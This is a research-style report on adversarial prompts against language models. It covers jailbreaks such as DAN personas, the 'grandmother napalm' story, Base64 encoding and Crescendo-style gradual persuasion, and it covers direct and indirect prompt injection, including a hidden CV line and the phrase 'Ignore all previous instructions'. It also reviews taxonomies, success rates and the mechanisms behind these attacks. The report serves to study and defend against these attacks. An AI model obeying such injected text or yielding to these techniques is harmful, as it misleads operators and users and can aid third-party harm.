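# Adversarial prompts that misuse large language models: their types, their prevalence, and the attention paid to them

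## What is an adversarial prompt?

An adversarial prompt is text written to make a language model act against the wishes of its vendor, its operator or its user. The vendor is the company that develops the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The operator builds a product with the model, such as an airline's customer-service chatbot, and the user is the person typing. One company can be both vendor and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. All three usually want the same thing from the model, but a user or an outsider may want something else and write an adversarial prompt to get it.

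### One stream of text

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. An application can instruct the model only through that sequence. The operator's instructions come first, usually in a block called the system prompt, followed by the user's message. If the application searches the web or opens a file, it adds the text it finds to the same sequence.

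In 2022 developers did this joining by hand. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) described a simple translation service built this way. The developer writes an instruction to translate English into Spanish, pastes the user's sentence underneath, and sends both to GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. If the user's sentence is itself an instruction, the model receives two instructions and has no reliable way to tell which one to follow.

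Ordinary software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely fixed it. An attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the box for a user name, and a carelessly built program pastes it into its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on then-current models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no separate channel for data because there is "only ever 'next token'".

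Vendors have since begun to wrap each part of the input in tags that give its role (system prompt, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning) and to train the model to give some roles priority. This helps, but the tags are more text in the same stream, and models also infer a passage's role from its style. For *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), researchers placed text in the user's message that imitated a model's private reasoning, and used probes of the model's internal activity to measure how strongly it represented that text as its own reasoning. Over 626 attempts, the more strongly it did so, the more often the attack worked. Rewriting the same content in a different style, with the tag unchanged, cut average success from 61% to 10%, according to a summary of the work that Willison quotes.

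A model can mistake text it retrieves for an instruction even without an attacker. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, describes a question-answering tool for his software's documentation that answered "What is the meaning of life?" as a gerbil. Its search step had retrieved release notes containing a sample command that told a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. Nobody wrote that command to mislead, so it is not an adversarial prompt in the sense used here, but the mechanism is the same.

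### Refusal training and filters

A model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. Vendors therefore train it further, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Preferred answers include refusals of requests that break the vendor's usage policy. This training creates a strong tendency to refuse such requests rather than a fixed rule, so the model's response can depend on wording. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Anything Now* that models with this training resisted forbidden questions asked plainly but were far more likely to answer them when a jailbreak prompt was added.

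Vendors add filters outside the model to check the user's message or the model's answer. These filters are often classifiers, which are models that only label text as allowed or disallowed. A recent example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still reported no "universal jailbreak" of its Claude Mythos model, while classing one jailbreak as potentially narrow. Safeguards in the broad sense also include monitoring and account bans, which act on the person rather than the text.

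### Jailbreak prompts and prompt injection

To sort an adversarial prompt, ask who wrote it, whose rules it breaks and who gets hurt.

A jailbreak prompt is a user's attempt to make a model break its vendor's rules. For example, a model trained never to reveal the ending of a detective novel would refuse a direct question about who did it, but might name the culprit if asked to play a retired librarian remembering last chapters. Real jailbreak prompts have used similar role-play to request dangerous information. A well-known one asked for a bedtime story in the manner of a late grandmother who used to recite recipes for napalm. Jailbreaks rarely harm the user, but they may embarrass the vendor, or harm a third party if the answer helps somebody commit a crime. In March 2024, Willison (2024) thought embarrassing screenshots were the most common risk and had not heard of a real crime that depended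 on a jailbreak, but that judgement is now more than two years old.

Prompt injection is an attack on an application. In the first publicised case, the data scientist Riley Goodside instructed GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the directions and answer "Haha pwned!!" instead, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning to the original instruction, saying that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not listen to them, but GPT-3 gave the same answer. No vendor's policy forbids those words, so training a model to refuse prohibited requests does not prevent the attack. Any harm falls on the operator, whose translation service no longer translates the text.

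An injection can come from someone who is not the model's user, which is called indirect prompt injection. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application for interview. The candidate never uses the recruiter's system, and the recruiter, who is the model's user, is misled. How much damage an indirect injection can do depends on the application. Willison points out that a translation app that starts talking like a pirate hurts nobody, but an assistant that can search and send its owner's email could do harm.

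Operators often write safety rules into the system prompt, so some adversarial prompts override both those rules and the operator's other instructions. Willison gives the example of the restrictions on image requests that OpenAI placed in ChatGPT's instructions.

Perhaps for this reason, people use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Some authors call jailbreaking "direct prompt injection", since the user types the text straight in. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, groups the two together in its 2025 list for language models, according to Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*. Shen and colleagues instead count prompt injection among the tricks that jailbreak prompts use. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) puts both under the heading "prompt hacking". In an essay on the teaching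 site Learn Prompting, the writer says he had the distinction wrong until he was corrected in an exchange on X that included Goodside and Willison.

By Willison's test, text is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. That distinction was clear in 2022, but it is less useful now that nearly every chatbot has a system prompt, because a user's message then always sits next to trusted text. The rest of this report classifies prompts by their aim instead. A jailbreak prompt is text a user writes to get an answer that the safeguards would refuse, whatever trick it relies on. Prompt injection is text that replaces or redirects the instructions an application has given its model, and it is indirect when it arrives in a web page, an email or a file. "Direct" prompt injection refers only to cases like Goodside's, where users type text that overrides an operator's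 instructions.

### Where the terms came from

The word "jailbreak" comes from phones, where it means removing the maker's restrictions. "Prompt injection" is a newer term. A Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked about "a prompt-injection attack" on services built around GPT-3 on 13 May 2022. Willison, who usually gets credit for the name, proposed it on 12 September 2022, the day after Goodside posted the translation trick, and chose it for the parallel with SQL injection. Willison (2025) has since credited @himbodhisattva. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble also reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, under the name "command injection".

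Perez and Ribeiro (2022) followed with an academic paper, *Ignore Previous Prompt*, on 17 November 2022. It describes a framework for composing adversarial prompts, which they tested on GPT-3. They studied "goal hijacking", which makes the model do a different task from the one it was given, and "prompt leaking", which makes it print its instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. ChatGPT came out two weeks later, and Shen and colleagues' collection of jailbreak prompts from public sites starts in December 2022.

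*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) reports that "Ignore all previous instructions", a version of the phrase in Perez and Ribeiro's title, would break any system prompt on OpenAI's leading models from September 2022 to July 2024. "Any" is probably too strong. In the 2023 contest that Schulhoff and colleagues ran, about 7% of the 276,506 recorded attempts to override ChatGPT's instructions worked. Some tasks were harder because they blocked particular words, but contestants would have succeeded much more often if one phrase had broken every system prompt.

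### Harmful requests that use no trick

Many people type a forbidden question in plain words. This is a harmful request but not an adversarial prompt, because nothing in the text is there to get round a safeguard. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formalise this distinction in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They start from a base harmful prompt *P* and define a jailbreak attack as a transformation τ that turns *P* into a new prompt *P′*, for instance by adding a suffix or by encoding the request in Base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Leaving *P* unchanged counts as a special case of τ.

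A high "attack success rate" is not evidence that jailbreak prompts are powerful if the model has hardly any safeguards. For example, Shen and colleagues report a mean rate of 0.857 for Dolly, an early open-source model, but they also say it showed minimal resistance even without jailbreak prompts.

Splitting a task is a different method, in which each request is harmless on its own. For example, a student whose college forbids essays written by AI might ask the model for three possible arguments about a poem, later for the best objection to the second, and later still for a livelier opening sentence. The model answers each question honestly, but the student breaks the rule by combining the answers into an essay. A dangerous task can be split in the same way, and a safeguard that looks at one message at a time won't detect it, because no message contains a trick or a forbidden request. A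 conversation that gradually builds up to something the model would have refused at the outset is still a jailbreak, because the forbidden request does eventually appear.

### Success rate and prevalence

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that produce the output the attacker wanted. In Chouldechova and colleagues' notation, with *n* base prompts, a model *L* and a judge *J* that gives each response a 1 or a 0, a test with one attempt per prompt yields

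$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

The judge of whether a response counts as a success may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model, and it is often wrong. The rule for counting successes matters at least as much. Some studies try each request many times and count it as a success if any response succeeds. If a prompt works on 5% of independent tries, fifty tries will produce at least one success about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and a reader who sees only the 92% figure will greatly overestimate how often a single try works.

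Prevalence is the share of a stated population (users, conversations, web pages) in which something occurs, and a prompt's success rate does not measure it. Suppose researchers take a strong jailbreak prompt from a forum, try it 200 times on a chatbot with 100,000 users, and get the forbidden answer 190 times, a success rate of 95%. If 20 of the users try a jailbreak in a given month, the prevalence of attempts is 0.02%. If 20,000 do, it is 20%. The success rate is 95% in both cases because the researchers didn't measure how many users try jailbreaks. If everyone who tried used that same prompt once, and it worked at the same rate, about 19 people would succeed in the first case and 19,000 in the second.

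Studies often report both success rates and prevalence. Shen and colleagues found five jailbreak prompts that reached a success rate of 0.95 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also found that 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts they gathered from public sources, or 9.3%, were jailbreak prompts. This second figure is the prevalence among prompts that people chose to share in the sources the researchers selected. Jailbreak prompts made up 25 of the 3,930 prompts from AIPRM, a general prompt-sharing service, and all 225 from a Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking, so a different mix of sources would have given a different overall percentage. None of these figures measures the share of ChatGPT's users who try jailbreak prompts.

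The success rate can vary widely even within one event. Schulhoff and colleagues ran a contest with $37,500 in prizes for making a model abandon its instructions and, in most of the tasks, print a harmless set phrase. Of the 41,596 prompts that contestants formally submitted, 83.2% worked, compared with 7.7% of the 560,161 they typed into the practice page. People submitted prompts they had already seen succeed, so the first figure mostly reflects finished attacks and the second reflects the trial and error of finding them. Neither figure measures how common adversarial prompts are in ordinary use, because all of the contest's 2,800 or so entrants came to attack.

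## What kinds of adversarial prompt are there?

A bedtime story about a grandmother's napalm recipes and a string of gibberish that a program found by trial and error are both jailbreak prompts. The people who use them may want the same answer, but a filter that catches one could easily miss the other. It therefore helps to sort adversarial prompts by how the text reaches the model, what technique it uses, and whether a person or a program wrote it, as well as by what the attacker wants.

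| Axis | Class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Forbidden content | An answer that the vendor's safeguards would refuse |
| | Task hijacking | Work or actions other than those the operator or user asked for |
| | System prompt disclosure | The operator's hidden instructions |
| | Theft of user data | Private information about a user or another person |
| | Model extraction | Enough of a model's outputs to train another model on them |
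| | Disruption | A service that becomes slow, expensive or useless |
| Route | Direct | The attacker types the text into the model |
| | Indirect | The attacker plants the text in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else |
| Technique | Bare command | The text orders the model to drop its instructions or not to refuse |
| | Persona | The model must answer as a character, often one without rules |
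| | Fiction | The request sits inside a story, game or hypothetical |
| | False authority | The writer poses as a developer, expert or boss, or imitates the format of trusted text |
| | Disguise of the text | Codes, misspellings, split words or another language hide the request from filters |
| | Gradual persuasion | The request builds up over several messages |
| | Many examples | The text contains a long run of invented exchanges in which a model complies |
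| | Machine-optimised text | A program has searched for characters that make the model more likely to comply |
| Author | Human | A person wrote the text |
| | Program | Software generated the text, often with another language model |

A prompt's place on one axis does not determine its place on the others. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Naik and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single technique can cause different harms, and that several techniques can lead to the same harm. The same independence applies to the prompt's author. A person can paste in a machine-optimised string found by somebody else's program, while *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes tools such as AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, which use a language model to write fairly coherent jailbreak prompts. Some combinations are probably rare. For example, gradual persuasion suits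 an attacker who can read the model's replies, which someone who has planted a line in a web page usually can't do.

### A persona prompt and a hidden line in a CV

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a family of prompts that Reddit users made popular. They ask ChatGPT to play an AI without restrictions. People wrote these prompts and give them to the model directly, usually to get forbidden content. The main technique is the persona, but DAN prompts also tend to include bare commands to disregard the vendor's rules. The same technique can serve other goals. In an experiment by Giarrusso and colleagues, students used DAN prompts to ask for harmful information and also to extract a secret word and a system prompt.

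In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. The goal is task hijacking, the route is indirect, and the author is again human. The technique is harder to name, but it is a bare command, because white lettering on a white page hides the words only from the recruiter and the model receives them in plain form. It would count as disguised if the applicant had encoded the line in Base64, and as false authority if the line claimed to come from the head of personnel. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of prompt injection by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), makes the same distinction. It treats text that formatting hides from human readers as a matter of delivery, and counts invisible characters as obfuscation only if they reach the model.

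### What the published schemes sort by

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted only by technique. They took 78 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat in early 2023. Three of them labelled the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns on the Learn Prompting site, and then revised the categories until they agreed on ten patterns in three types:

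- **Pretending** changes the setting of the conversation but leaves the question as it was, for example by turning it into a role-playing game.
- **Attention shifting** changes the task as well. The model has to continue a text or predict what a program would print, and the forbidden answer comes out along the way.
- **Privilege escalation** tries to switch the restrictions off, for example by invoking a "developer mode".

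Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts, privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in 5. Liu and colleagues also measured success rates by pattern, which ranged from 69.0% for prompts built around a program to 93.5% for prompts that simulate a jailbreak. These averages are too high because two of the eight topics they tested, political campaigning and government decisions, had no restrictions. A prompt's type is also a poor predictor of whether it works. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times in their tests and DAN 9.0 succeeded in all 200 attempts, though both would fall in the same classes on all four axes. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI having learned to block the older versions.

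Rao and colleagues classify techniques using categories from linguistics. Orthographic techniques change the script or encoding, lexical ones rely on particular trigger words, and morpho-syntactic ones exploit sentence structure, for instance by leaving a sentence unfinished for the model to complete. Semantic techniques work through the meaning of an instruction, and pragmatic ones through context, such as role-play or pleading. This scheme is more systematic than a list of known tricks, but classifying an attack still takes judgement because the categories can overlap. An encoded instruction, for example, also has a meaning that the model must follow, so Rao and colleagues call an attack semantic only when meaning plays the most important part.

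Their second axis is intent, which has three classes: leaking information, generating content that breaks the system's principles, and degrading performance. They distinguish intent from outcome, since a prompt meant to leak an application's instructions may only stop it from answering. They also use "jailbreak" for any deliberate departure from the developer's intentions. Their main example is a user who gets an English-to-Spanish translator to produce Hindi, which is listed as task hijacking in the table above.

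HackAPrompt, a contest that Schulhoff and colleagues ran in 2023, produced the largest of the early collections, with over 600,000 prompts. They compiled a list of 29 techniques by taking those in earlier papers, removing duplicates and adding the tricks their contestants had invented. In their list, one technique can be a *kind* of another, as a typo is a kind of obfuscation, or a *part* of another. For example, a simple instruction is part of a "special case" attack, which adds a claim that some special rule applies. The second relation allows for prompts that combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis point out that the list has no class for social engineering.

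The early schemes differ most in how they classify goals. Rao and colleagues class what Perez and Ribeiro call "goal hijacking" as degraded performance. Schulhoff and colleagues put it under "harmful information generation", even when the model only prints a harmless phrase, because an attacker who can force one phrase may be able to force a toxic one. Giarrusso and colleagues use "goal hijacking" for a family of techniques. Rao and colleagues use "denial of service" for attacks that stop the model from responding, while Schulhoff and colleagues use it for attacks that make the model write so much that other users can't access it. Neither group lists model extraction, perhaps because each prompt in such a campaign can look ordinary and only the number of prompts reveals the attack.

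*SoK* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey in the same format as Damianakis and Psounis's, first groups attacks by what the attacker can see. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's replies, and in a white-box attack they can inspect its parameters. The survey lists techniques within each group and breaks them into "atomic" units that may overlap. Access matters for judging how hard an attack is to develop, but it is not a property of the text. An attacker can optimise a string on an open model with full access and then paste it into a closed one, where the defender sees the same characters however the string was developed. *SoK* also lists indirect injection beside single-turn and multi-turn attacks as an "interaction pattern", although indirect injection describes where the text comes from and the other two describe how many messages the attack takes.

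Security organisations write for people who have to defend whole systems, and their categories reflect this. According to Damianakis and Psounis:

- MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, crosses the attacker's tactics with techniques.
- NIST, the American standards institute, crosses the attacker's objectives with their capabilities.
- The security company HiddenLayer sorts by tactic and objective but mixes in the route.
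- OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection sorts by how the text arrives, how it spreads and how the attacker encodes it.

OWASP's wider list also mixes causes with effects. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition keeps prompt injection in first place and has a separate entry for "hidden context exposure". An injection used to read a system prompt seems to fall under both.

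These organisations and the researchers also disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and it counts a prompt as a "direct" injection even when the user sets off unexpected behaviour by accident. According to an article in SC Media, OWASP's 2023 definition was narrow and closely tied to jailbreaks, and by 2025 the definition had broadened and drew a clearer line between direct and indirect injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which compares these attacks to malware, instead treats the two as successive steps, in which injection gets the attacker's text into an application and jailbreaking then gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Some attacks need both steps, but many need only one. Goodside's translation trick needed no jailbreak because it involved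 no request that a safeguard would refuse, and a DAN user needs no injection because they type directly into the chat box.

The term "privilege escalation" causes similar confusion. Liu and colleagues use it for one type of jailbreak prompt, while *The Promptware Kill Chain* uses it for jailbreaking as a whole. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes two meanings. The first is getting past a refusal, including by means of personas, many examples or machine-optimised suffixes. The second is steering an agent (a model that can act, for instance by sending email) into misusing permissions it already has, which doesn't require getting past a refusal. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* therefore classes DAN as privilege escalation, while Rao and colleagues class it as "cognitive hacking", a pragmatic technique.

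To measure how inconsistent published schemes are, Damianakis and Psounis collected 1,488 categories from 44 of them. They found that 779 described how an attacker constructs the text, while the other 709 described something else, such as the goal, the route or the search method. Their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, covers only construction and has six classes, which correspond roughly to the technique axis above. It splits false authority in two because claiming to be the boss in prose and forging a system message require different defences. It also places three other techniques in existing classes. Many examples count as forged conversation, gradual persuasion as social engineering spread over several turns, and a machine-optimised string usually as obfuscation. None of the 1,488 categories required a seventh class, but this is a fairly weak test because the same people designed the classes and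 did the matching.

Their comparison does show a gap, since only eight of the 29 schemes they compare most closely have a category for text that imitates trusted formatting. MITRE ATLAS has one, but the NIST and OWASP schemes do not. Yet such imitation appeared in 76% of the 4,000 templates they sampled from LLMail-Inject, a contest to attack a simulated email assistant that had defences.

### The challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails*

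Giarrusso and colleagues checked their taxonomy against attacks they had collected themselves. They gave 48 students on a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students worked in groups on nine tasks. In the three tasks about data, they tried to draw out gender bias, ethnic bias or private information. In the three about the model, they tried to make it produce physically harmful information, other harmful information or false statements. In the three about the system prompt, they tried to make it break an arbitrary rule, reveal a secret word or reveal part of the prompt.

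This produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, with about three adversarial messages each. The attack succeeded in 185 of them, or 13.6%. The researchers labelled every dialogue by hand, with as many labels as it needed. They drew the labels from earlier papers and refined them after seeing the students' attacks, which is part of the reason the scheme fits these dialogues. The scheme has three levels, with seven families at the top. The table below adds two other groups that the researchers counted, plain requests and automatic attacks.

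| Family | What it includes | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Role-play, stories, a research pretext | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Orders to ignore instructions, not to refuse, or to open with a set phrase | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Distractions, puzzles, very long inputs | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Claims of authority, emotional appeals, urgency, threats | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
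| Data poisoning | Escalating steps, many examples, false premises | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Misspellings, other alphabets, rare languages | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is in developer mode or already jailbroken | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| No technique | A plain request | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |
| Automatic attacks | Strings that programs had found in earlier research | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |

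("Data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data. Here it means filling the conversation with misleading material.)

Impersonation and fiction was the most common family, appearing in 51% of dialogues. Automatic attacks succeeded most often, but there were only 51 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Plain requests succeeded 6.4% of the time, compared with 14.2% for all other dialogues combined, so using some technique seems to have helped. Comparisons between techniques are less reliable because the tasks differed so much in difficulty. Attempts to break the arbitrary rule succeeded 48% of the time, which raises the overall success rate of any technique students used on that task.

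Role-play was the most common technique in combined attacks. It appeared in 331 dialogues, 240 of which asked the model to act as another AI. Orders to ignore the context appeared in 244 dialogues and innocent-sounding pretexts in 240. Students who used a single technique most often chose the innocent pretext (51 dialogues), which was also the only technique that appeared in at least one success on every task. Students who only built up to the request in steps succeeded in 12 of 36 dialogues.

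Giarrusso and colleagues suggest that attackers combine techniques to make them more effective, but their figures only weakly support this. Dictating the opening words of the answer succeeded in 31.1% of dialogues. Their most effective pair, which added a legitimate aim alongside the harmful one, succeeded in 6 of 20 (30%). Successful dialogues had an average of 1.78 of the labels in the table, compared with 1.80 for all dialogues. DAN, which is itself a combination, did well with 7 successes in 22 dialogues, but that is too few to rank it confidently.

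The researchers then tested whether the taxonomy could help a model spot jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the users' messages from 91 successful dialogues, leaving out the attacks on the system prompt. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. All 91 were real attacks, so the test could not show whether the taxonomy produced more false alarms. Naming the techniques was much harder, since GPT-5 had to pick out those likely to make the model comply in its next reply. Even with the taxonomy, it found on average only 26% of the technique families that the human labellers had marked, up from 22% without it.

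### Counting prompts by type

Most adversarial prompts mix techniques, so counts by type add up to more than the number of prompts. The shares for Liu and colleagues' three types add up to 122% of their sample, and the Sapienza table contains 2,457 labels for 1,364 dialogues. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 injection templates from public benchmarks and found that the median template combined three techniques from two of their six classes. In their data, 38.3% of templates used techniques from a single class.

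To get shares that add up to 100%, a researcher has to give each prompt a single label, and the choice of label for mixed prompts can reverse the ranking. Suppose that of 100 prompts, 30 use only a persona, 20 use only a bare command and 50 use both. Personas then appear in 80 prompts and commands in 70. Personas lead by 80 to 20 if the researcher counts every mixed prompt as a persona, but commands lead by 70 to 30 if the researcher counts them all as commands.

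Success rates by type have a related problem, because a successful dialogue counts as a success for every technique in it, including any that made no difference. Measuring a technique's contribution would require comparing prompts that include it with otherwise identical prompts that don't, which neither Liu and colleagues nor Giarrusso and colleagues did.

Counts also depend on how broad the classes are. Schulhoff and colleagues found that nearly every HackAPrompt entry was a "compound instruction", meaning that it contained at least two instructions for the model. In Damianakis and Psounis's benchmark, 99% of the templates fall in the class for manipulating the instruction itself, which includes any plain command. Readers can learn very little from figures like these about how attackers differ.

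Large collections need automatic labelling, which introduces errors. Schulhoff and colleagues had GPT-4 classify 1,000 contest prompts, and it agreed with their labels about 75% of the time. They write that the most common type after simple and compound instructions is an order to ignore the context, but in a chart caption they give "context continuation" instead. Newer models can do better when the classes have precise definitions. Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5, and its class labels on 300 records matched one author's with a score of 0.97 out of 1.

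Even perfect labels would describe only the prompts in the collection. Obfuscation appears in 5% of Damianakis and Psounis's benchmark templates but in 69% of those from LLMail-Inject, where contestants had to get past defences and could keep adjusting their attacks. In HackAPrompt, the rules led to a new technique. Success against ChatGPT earned double points, but ChatGPT kept adding words after the target phrase, which invalidated the answer. One team padded its prompt with thousands of extra tokens so that the model had room left only for the phrase.

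## How do jailbreak prompts get past a model's refusals?

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced tricks as different as orders never to apologise, role-play and codes to two weaknesses in how vendors train models, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Many later explanations of jailbreaks start from these two weaknesses.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

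A chatbot is trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict. In one attack that Wei and colleagues tested, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, so the model's training favours following it. Once the model has written the phrase, it is unlikely to refuse, because people rarely agree to something enthusiastically and then decline it in the next sentence.

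GPT-4 answered 7 of 32 harmful requests under this attack, compared with 1 when asked plainly and 2 when the required opening was only a greeting. A prompt that forbade the usual language of refusal got answers to 8 requests, and one that reversed those rules got none. The samples are small, but each comparison changes only the part of the prompt that should matter if the explanation is right.

Mismatched generalisation arises because models learn language from a much wider range of text than they learn refusal from, so a model may understand an input that its safety training never covered. When Wei and colleagues encoded the requests in Base64, GPT-4's greater ability made it easier to jailbreak than GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the encoded text.

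Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data or internal workings of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so they tested their explanation indirectly, by designing attacks based on it and checking whether they worked. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the explanation as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for these failures as poorly understood. More direct evidence has come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and study.

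### Personas and fiction

Persona prompts mainly exploit competing objectives, because a refusal would break both the user's instruction and the character. DAN prompts increase this pressure by adding dense instructions on how to play the part. Placing a request inside a story works in much the same way, since the natural response is to continue the scene.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how a persona changes a model's internal activity. They had three open-weight models answer the same questions in up to 275 roles and recorded the average activity for each role. The roles differed most along a dimension from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as consultants and evaluators. The default assistant was near the sober end. They subtracted the average for the other roles from the average for the default assistant to get the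 "Assistant Axis", a direction that measures how assistant-like the model's current character is.

Persona jailbreaks produced harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, while the same questions without a persona did so in 0.5% to 4.5%. The researchers then tried holding the model near its usual character. If *h* is the internal activity at some layer, *v* the Assistant Axis and *τ* a chosen minimum, they replaced *h* with

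$$h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

This method changes the model's activity only when it isn't assistant-like enough, and then raises it just to the minimum. In the two models tested this way, it cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

Drifting away from the assistant character therefore seems to cause much of the problem, but the choice of character matters too. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant character. If vendors train mainly the assistant character to refuse, and a persona prompt brings out a different one, then persona jailbreaks also involve mismatched generalisation.

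### Disguised and translated text

Disguises are the clearest case of mismatched generalisation, because the model can read the disguised text but its refusal training doesn't carry over to it. Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models learned to read more kinds of text. They also noted that a filter less capable than the model may miss the attack. For example, a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a request written in it. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

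Translating a prompt can also get it past a model's refusals, especially if the new language has little training text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the internal direction for the assistant character in other languages with the one for English, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.918 for languages with plenty of training text, 0.860 for those with a moderate amount and 0.713 for those with little. If refusals are part of the assistant character, this may help explain why they can weaken in translation, but the scores don't measure refusals directly.

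Combining techniques makes a prompt less like anything in the safety training. Wei and colleagues' strongest combination worked on 94% of the 32 requests for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude v1.3, far more than any of its parts tested alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined. A vendor would struggle to train against every combination, because even eight techniques can be combined in 247 ways.

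### Gradual persuasion

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named this technique Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The user starts with an innocuous question and builds each new message on the model's last reply, so each step looks small. Russinovich et al. attribute its success to models' tendency to follow patterns and to give weight to recent text, particularly their own. The tendency to continue the conversation then competes with the tendency to refuse. Mismatched generalisation probably also contributed, since safety benchmarks at the time tested only single messages.

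Their most informative experiment had a mild goal, which was to get Meta's LLaMA-2 70b to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The conversation asked for a short history of English profanity, then for a history of the word, and finally for a paragraph using "it". The researchers estimated the chance of compliance from the first word of the model's reply:

| Conversation before the last step | How the last step refers to the word | Estimated compliance |
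|---|---|---|
| Both histories | "It" | 99.9% |
| Only the history of the word | "It" | 17.3% |
| Both histories | By name | Under 1% |

In the last row, the user asks for the same thing in plainer words. The attack worked when the forbidden word came from the model's own earlier text and failed when it came from the user. Compliance still rose to about 100% after the researchers removed the most influential sentence of that earlier text, so no single sentence was essential. These results come from one model and one harmless example, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to the rest.

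Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes research at the Wharton School suggesting that models may be vulnerable to many of the tactics that influence people. The cause may differ, since a model could reproduce the pattern simply because people in the conversations it was trained on tend to continue with something once they have gone along with it.

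Defences built for single messages can fail against attacks spread over several messages. One such defence, "circuit breakers", is a form of training meant to disrupt a model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that in earlier tests, circuit breakers cut the success rate of various single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%, but 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded. Another model judged whether the Crescendo attacks had succeeded, and it was sometimes wrong. Some models resist multi-turn attacks better than single-message ones. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that this was true of all three Amazon models among the 15 closed models tested by the networking company Cisco.

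### Long runs of examples

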